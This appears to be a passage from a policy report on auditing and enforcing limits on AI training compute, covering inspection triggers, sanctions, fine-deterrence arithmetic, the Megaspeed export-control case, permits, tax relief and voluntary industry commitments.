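The gap is worth investigating even though it is less than 5% of the total. It represents about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so two months with gaps this size would exceed the European threshold. If the developer had promised to keep capabilities research at 15% of its compute, 4.8 million hidden hours of research would bring the true figure to about 19%.

The developer is both the customer and the operator at the campus, so without the SPV's filing there would have been nothing to check the developer's log against. If the SPV had owned only the building, the chip count would have had to come from the supplier's sales records.

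### Auditors, inspections and publication

The auditor in this example needs access to a laboratory's most sensitive records, enough technical skill to scrutinise them, and independence from all the companies involved. Few firms have all three. The Commerce Department has already approved private consultants to check security at some foreign sites. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm does this for a GPU installation at KAUST, a Saudi university. While at another firm, its staff had helped design the controlled environment behind the compute framework of G42, an Emirati AI company.

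As that disclosure illustrates, people who understand such systems have often built them or sold advice about them, and a consultancy that argues for more verification may profit from it. The regulator could bar auditors from checking systems they designed. It could also choose the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on developers, so a laboratory could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

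**When to inspect.** Most mismatches should lead first to a question and then to a request for records. A visit would follow if the answers did not settle the matter, or at once in more serious cases:

- a large stock of chips fails its location check or stops replying
- power readings indicate training that nobody declared
- an employee reports hidden machines or a false log
- an operator refuses to produce a log that matches its hash

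Some visits should be random, because a company that knows what triggers an inspection can avoid one by keeping its figures just inside the limits. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no practical means of spot-checking had been developed under either the American order or the EU's AI Act.

**What to publish.** Researchers at the Institute for Progress generally favour public disclosure of how far AI companies have automated their own research. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion, argues that disclosure would let outside experts study the trend. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification. Publication is essential if competing laboratories are to trust each other's restraint, since they cannot respond to figures that only a regulator sees.

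Each developer's percentages could be public while the site-by-site chip counts and the list of suppliers stay confidential. Fortnightly percentages could still give something away. If the share for capabilities research jumps from 50% to 70%, competitors could guess that a large training run has begun. Publishing the figures two or three months late would make that clue less valuable, but it would also make the figures less useful during a slowdown, when competitors want to know what a laboratory is doing now.

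### Confidentiality, small providers and the regulator's staff

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for the developer's log than for the operators' totals, because the log can include code, datasets and customers' conversations. The log should stay on the developer's premises. The auditor could work there on offline machines and leave with only totals and a list of discrepancies. Cloud companies should never see the log or learn how much compute their customer rents from a rival. A developer that still objects would have to propose another way to confirm its figures, since the operators' totals do not record what the compute was used for.

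For small providers, the fixed cost matters more than the number of customers. If staff, software and audits cost $1 million a year, a provider with 10,000 H100s, fully rented at $2 an hour each, would spend less than 1% of its roughly $175 million revenue on them. A provider with 500 chips would earn less than $9 million and spend over a tenth of it. Exempting small sites is therefore reasonable, and it also keeps sensitive records away from companies that may protect them badly. The servers that Lava found belonged to about 300 organisations, with only around $100 million of hardware between them. Sites under common ownership should count together, or an owner could stay exempt by building many small ones.

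A regulator could manage the reports and inspections with a small staff. Three hundred registered sites reporting monthly would file 3,600 reports a year. If one in 20 raised a question that took two days to settle, follow-up would take 360 staff days. Thirty week-long inspections by teams of five would take another 750. On these assumptions, about five full-time staff could handle both, though they would need skills that laboratories pay very well for.

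If a broad trigger such as the 1,000-chip speed threshold put even 2,000 customers on the inspection list, the same staff could not visit a tenth of them. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects its remote access rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, and doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all. Regular visits to fewer sites would probably achieve more than a long list that inspectors never finish.

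### Sites in other countries

Companies can respond to monitoring by moving their computing work elsewhere. According to the law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 China rented about a fifth of its AI compute abroad, and about a third of the compute it could use for the most advanced models. Although these customers were avoiding an export ban, which is a stronger reason to move than a monthly report, the capacity did move within a few years.

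A government can monitor some of this work without anyone else's consent. It can require its own developers to declare every compute provider they use worldwide, and it can allow chip exports only if the buyer agrees to register the chips and answer location checks. Neither measure covers a foreign developer that uses foreign chips. Heim and colleagues conclude that the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

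Countries might begin by exchanging their compute totals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. It also notes that compute is contested, because some countries already restrict hardware sales. A government has good reason to withhold its totals if it suspects they will later be used to guide export controls.

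Rival states would want stronger evidence than a domestic regulator needs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals alone, such as a model's training compute or the share of compute used for training, would not be enough for them. A laboratory that files false figures risks trouble with its own government, whereas a state that cheats can order its companies, auditors and power suppliers to back up its false figures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can check each other's compliance.

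The technical tools for such checks are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that enforcing a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Meters built into the chips could eventually count operations without relying on the operator's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If development had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

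## Enforcement against owners, operators and customers

An auditor who finds 4.8 million missing chip-hours can ask the company to explain them, but without the threat of a sanction the company has little reason to answer truthfully. Governments can choose from many sanctions, which differ in whom they hurt and when they can be applied. A fine on a cloud company costs its shareholders money, while cutting off its chip supply can also hurt every business that rents machines from it. A city can refuse a building permit before a site exists, but a prosecution may come years after a training run has finished.

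| Sanction | Whom it reaches | Legal basis | Typical speed | Harm to uninvolved tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Whoever owed the duty | The statute that created the duty | Months to years | Low, unless the operator goes bankrupt |
| Criminal charge | Companies and individual managers | Criminal law, usually for deliberate breaches | Years | Low |
| Refusal or loss of an export licence | Chip sellers and the sites they supply | Export-control law | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Moderate, because the site cannot expand |
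| Blacklisting | A named company | Export-control law | Immediate once officials decide | High, because parts and updates may stop too |
| Order to cut off a customer | One customer, through the operator | A specific statute or licence condition | Hours to days | Low if the customer has separate machines |
| Refusal of a building permit or grid connection | The company building the site | Planning and utility law | Before the site opens | None before opening; high if power stops later |
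| Loss of tax relief or public contracts | Owner or operator | Tax and procurement law | Weeks to months | Low |
| Loan default | Borrower, often an SPV | The loan contract | Weeks | High if the lender takes over the site |

The speeds are rough estimates, and a lawsuit can delay any of these measures.

### Fines and criminal liability

In the United States, violating export controls can cost a company far more than violating a state AI safety law. According to the Greenberg Traurig advisory on Mondaq, a civil penalty can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Criminal convictions can carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Officials generally prosecute only the worst cases, such as deliberate evasion.

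The limit based on value matters most when the equipment is expensive. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without a licence. This was the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security had imposed, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The bureau alleged 54 violations, and at $370,000 each the penalty would have been only $20 million. The last alleged violation was in June 2022, more than three and a half years before the settlement.

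A company can also be penalised for other companies' transfers. Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million after its Chinese affiliate arranged for local suppliers to deliver equipment to SMIC's Beijing company. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* explains that the bureau held Exyte responsible for "causing" the suppliers' violations. By the same reasoning, a fund that owns a data centre abroad and presses its operator to accept a restricted customer might cause a violation even if it never handled a chip. A fund with no say over customers would be much harder to penalise.

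Companies that report their own violations pay smaller penalties. Exyte could have been fined $5.7 million. The German manufacturer Bosch paid about $36 million for unlicensed exports to Huawei, which was half the value of the goods and a quarter of the legal maximum. The Justice Department also declined to prosecute Bosch, citing its disclosure and cooperation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Because outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre, a compute regulator could offer similar discounts, but it should limit them to companies that report violations before they have reason to expect discovery.

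Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither penalty applies to a landlord or cloud company that provides no models of its own.

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026, would attach the penalty to the site. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that companies could owe up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading information. A daily fine gives an owner a reason to correct a late report quickly, but the total depends heavily on when the count begins. If an operator files a false report and the government discovers it 90 days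 later, the maximum fine is either $90 million or almost nothing, depending on whether those 90 days count.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced could remove California's penalty, but Representative Trahan has been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

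### Comparing a fine with the cost of a training run

In the earlier examples, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $139 million, at an assumed $2 per H100-hour. Suppose a developer expects the model to earn 20% more than that, or $167 million, and would have to abandon the run if it obeyed the law. Breaking the law is then worth $28 million to the developer. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed:

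$28 million ÷ 0.2 = $140 million

That is about the whole rental cost of the run. The existing and proposed penalties apply to different breaches, but their maximum sizes can be compared with this figure:

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Above $28 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| EU, company with $1 billion in turnover | $30 million | $6 million | No |
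| EU, company with $10 billion in turnover | $300 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Data Center Oversight Act, 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | No |
| US export controls, transaction worth $139 million | $278 million | $56 million | Yes |

The last row assumes the government would value the transaction at the rental price. It might use the value of the chips instead, and no penalty under the remote access rule has yet settled which value applies.

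SB 53's penalty cap can deter violations of most of the law's duties, even though it looks small here, because those duties do not require anyone to abandon a training run. If a developer would save $100,000 by not filing a report, an expected penalty of $200,000 is enough to make it file. The cap is inadequate when an honest report would lead a regulator to delay or forbid the run, because the developer then stands to gain millions of dollars by hiding the run.

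Larger fines deter less when payment is delayed. With immediate payment, the export penalty deters this developer as long as the chance of being caught is above 10%. If payment comes 3.7 years later, as in the Applied Materials case, and the developer discounts future money at 15% a year, the $278 million penalty is worth about $166 million to it at the start, and the chance of being caught must be above about 17% to deter it.

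Taking away the model could deter the developer without any fine. A 20% chance of losing $167 million in revenue costs the developer $33 million on average, more than the $28 million it hopes to gain. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, some Federal Trade Commission settlements have required companies to delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. It is difficult to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights, but a model is worth much less to a company that cannot sell it openly.

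All these results depend heavily on the expected profit. If the developer thought the model would earn $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $4.3 billion. Even the largest plausible fine may not deter a laboratory that believes the next model will decide which company leads the industry, so a regulator would need to find the run early enough to stop it.

### Cutting off chips and customers

The Commerce Department can restrict a company's future chip supplies faster than it can collect a fine. It can suspend a company's export privileges for up to 180 days, without a prior hearing, to prevent an imminent violation. According to WilmerHale, the remote access rule also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence for specified items going to certain people or places. Such a letter can stop one shipment without putting anyone on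 a public blacklist.

The best-known blacklist is the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who is on it. According to the Federal Register, the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The committee can add a company without proving a violation. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS adds 26 companies to the Entity List* (2024), it needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

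Blacklisting a data-centre operator does not remove its installed chips, but it can gradually affect tenants because spare parts, maintenance and software updates may also need licences. Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical-design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that some of these arose because updates remained available to an existing customer after it joined the Entity List. A blacklisted cloud company could therefore lose security updates, leaving its innocent customers less safe.

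An order to cut off a single customer does less damage, but the government needs a legal basis for it. Export law provides one for certain foreign customers, but it does not cover an American developer that trains a dangerous model in the United States. State laws on frontier developers mainly require disclosure. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

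### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was a major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly these powers can work. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and notes that some of the chips may have gone to China.

The Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises:

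- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. In the same month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

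The departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. The suspected diversion of chips to China therefore remains an allegation.

Separately, The New York Times reported in October 2026 that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, a claim China rejects. The executive had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN found that officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said that investigators had not reached a conclusion.

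Political pressure rose quickly after these reports. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. The listing took effect as soon as the government made it available for public inspection, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts still demanded to know why the listing had taken so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

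Nvidia's decision to stop selling came 17 months before the government's listing. A supplier can act on suspicion because it doesn't have to give a customer a hearing or wait for officials to vote. But it can also decide not to act, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned whether Nvidia made a serious effort to find out who its customer was. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents working on it. House Democrats are investigating possible influence on the department, which maintains that it followed proper procedure.

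Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, says the department left out a designation called "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology. He argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another worldwide rule already puts advanced AI chips under American control wherever they are made. Under the listing, officials will by default deny Megaspeed a licence, whereas other companies in the region only have to apply for one. On this view, the omission of Footnote 4 matters mainly for less powerful chips.

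The listed companies include a lender, Apex, which is the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral and had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error, denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the decision.

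If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex would presumably need an American licence to take the chips, and officials would probably refuse. The listing has therefore made the collateral much less useful to the lender, even though nobody has established that Apex did anything wrong.

### Permits, power, tax relief and loans

A government has the most influence over a data centre before it opens, because the owner has not yet earned anything from the site and no tenants depend on it. A local authority could refuse a building permit until the owner had named the operator and agreed to admit inspectors. Whether it has that power depends on state planning law, which usually concerns matters such as land use, noise and traffic. A town council is also poorly placed to judge a frontier developer's safety practices, so it would do better to ask only for proof that the site is registered with a national regulator.

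The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. It has not become law. The bill would put pressure on the whole industry, including owners who have done nothing wrong, but existing sites such as Colossus could still be used to train larger models, and companies could build more capacity abroad.

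The government could also enforce the rules through power connections. A law of December 2026 deals only with data centres' grid costs, but a legislature could use the same point of control to regulate computing. Before a utility connected a large site, the owner would have to show its entry in the chip register and a contract that requires the operator to keep logs. Large campuses often take their power in stages. If a site with 200 megawatts wanted another 100, the utility could withhold the increase until the owner filed its missing reports. Existing tenants would keep their power, whereas disconnecting the whole site would also stop the work of innocent tenants.

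In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and can regulate only what Congress allows, while the states control retail sales and the siting of power plants, according to National Law Review's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* (2025). Congress would therefore probably have to expressly authorise a federal condition about compute. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) reports that some developers are building off-grid power supplies to avoid the usual connection process. A rule tied only to the grid would miss those sites, so the duty should also apply to large on-site power plants.

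**Tax relief.** Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, so an exemption from a 6% tax on them is worth $180 million. That is more than the rental cost of the 10^26 FLOP run. A state could make the exemption depend on accurate compute reports and reclaim the money after a serious breach. The condition would apply again whenever the owner replaced its chips. Because an SPV may have no spare cash to repay, the state could instead pay the relief in yearly instalments and stop after a serious breach.

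**Public contracts.** US agencies can suspend a contractor immediately while they investigate and can usually bar it from new contracts for up to three years. These penalties would matter to the large cloud companies but not to an investment vehicle that sells nothing to the government. Agencies rely on a few cloud suppliers, so barring one could disrupt public services. A narrower response would be to refuse the company new contracts until it had corrected its reports.

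If a loan agreement treats a false compute report as a default, the threat of default may work faster than a prosecution. But the regulator is not a party to the agreement and cannot make the lender enforce it. Many lenders would rather waive a breach than take over a half-empty data centre, and some may have a commercial interest in the borrower's customers. A law could require borrowers to send the regulator any waiver of a compute-reporting condition, so that it at least knows about the breach.

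### Disputes over legal authority

The main doubt about the remote access rule is whether a court would find that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the power to impose penalties under it. The bureau advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, and confirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that advice.

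The bureau can argue that its new rule still regulates chips, because the law covers their later transfer as well as their export, and a change of user counts as a transfer even if the chips stay where they are.

Opponents can answer that the customer receives only the results of calculations and never possesses an item. They can also cite the bureau's past support for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act. According to WilmerHale, the bureau apparently backed the bill because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins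 on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Neither argument is clearly decisive. The bureau's case is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that the seller knows will serve restricted customers, because the shipment is an ordinary export. It is weaker when an operator bought its chips lawfully years ago and only its customers have changed. A court could uphold the first use of the rule and reject the second, leaving the bureau with much less control over existing data centres than over new chip supplies.

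Companies may still hesitate to sue, partly because the bureau that issued the rule will also decide on their next licence. Johnson reports that the bureau issued the rule without prior public comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for public comment and court review, though a company can still argue that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

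The bureau also claims that its 2023 control on data centres used mainly by Chinese companies already made some compute rentals unlawful. The control restricted sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review (2026), the text did not expressly mention selling computing power as a service, and in 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce separate restrictions on such services. WilmerHale reports that the bureau nevertheless expects companies that violated the 2023 control to disclose this themselves.

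An operator that discloses an old contract may earn the kind of discount Bosch received, but it also admits to facts that the bureau could use against it. If it stays silent, it can later argue that the government gave no fair warning, a defence American courts take seriously. Strict liability does not remove this defence, because the dispute is about what the law required, not what the operator knew. The bureau could encourage disclosure by promising not to fine companies that relied on its published advice.

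**New statutes.** Congress may soon settle part of the dispute. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act in the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that Lau and colleagues describe would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on access through overseas data centres. A clear statute would support future enforcement, but it would not prove that the older contracts were unlawful.

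State "right to compute" laws also limit enforcement. Montana passed the first in 2025. Under that law, the government can restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restrictions are necessary and narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. An operator in Montana could use the law to challenge a state or local order to shut down its machines. A simple duty to register a site would be easier to defend because the owner could keep using the chips. Federal law prevails over state law, so the Montana law cannot block a valid federal rule. Its main effect is therefore to make a national scheme more important.

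### Voluntary commitments

Companies can agree to safety measures faster than legislatures can pass laws, and no court has to decide whether an agency had the authority to request them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

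NDTV Profit lists the accord's six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include most of the leading American developers and the largest chip supplier, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own much of the capacity those developers rent. An auditor under the accord might therefore examine a developer's compute log without any right to see its cloud suppliers' records. The investors and landlords behind the data centres have also made no promise under the accord.

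The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 follows the same pattern for electricity. Seven technology companies promised to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need, and to make minimum payments even if they use less power than planned. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power* points out that the pledge has no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. But regulators and consumer groups may cite it as the industry's accepted standard in decisions on the terms for a new site. If a utility writes the pledge's terms into a power contract, they bind the customer whether or not the customer signed the pledge.

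Nvidia relies on its commercial power to enforce location checks on chips at some overseas cloud companies. It imposes the checks voluntarily, but a cloud company that refuses them could lose its supply. Nvidia announced the checks shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, while legislators were trying to make similar checks compulsory.

California's SB 53 lets a large developer decide much of what its safety framework contains, but the developer can be fined for failing to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer committed in its framework to a compute disclosure every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, it could be fined up to $1 million for missing one. However, the developer can write a vaguer framework the following year. A legislature could prevent this by setting a few minimum commitments in law, including accurate compute totals and a full list of suppliers,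 and leaving the rest to the developer.
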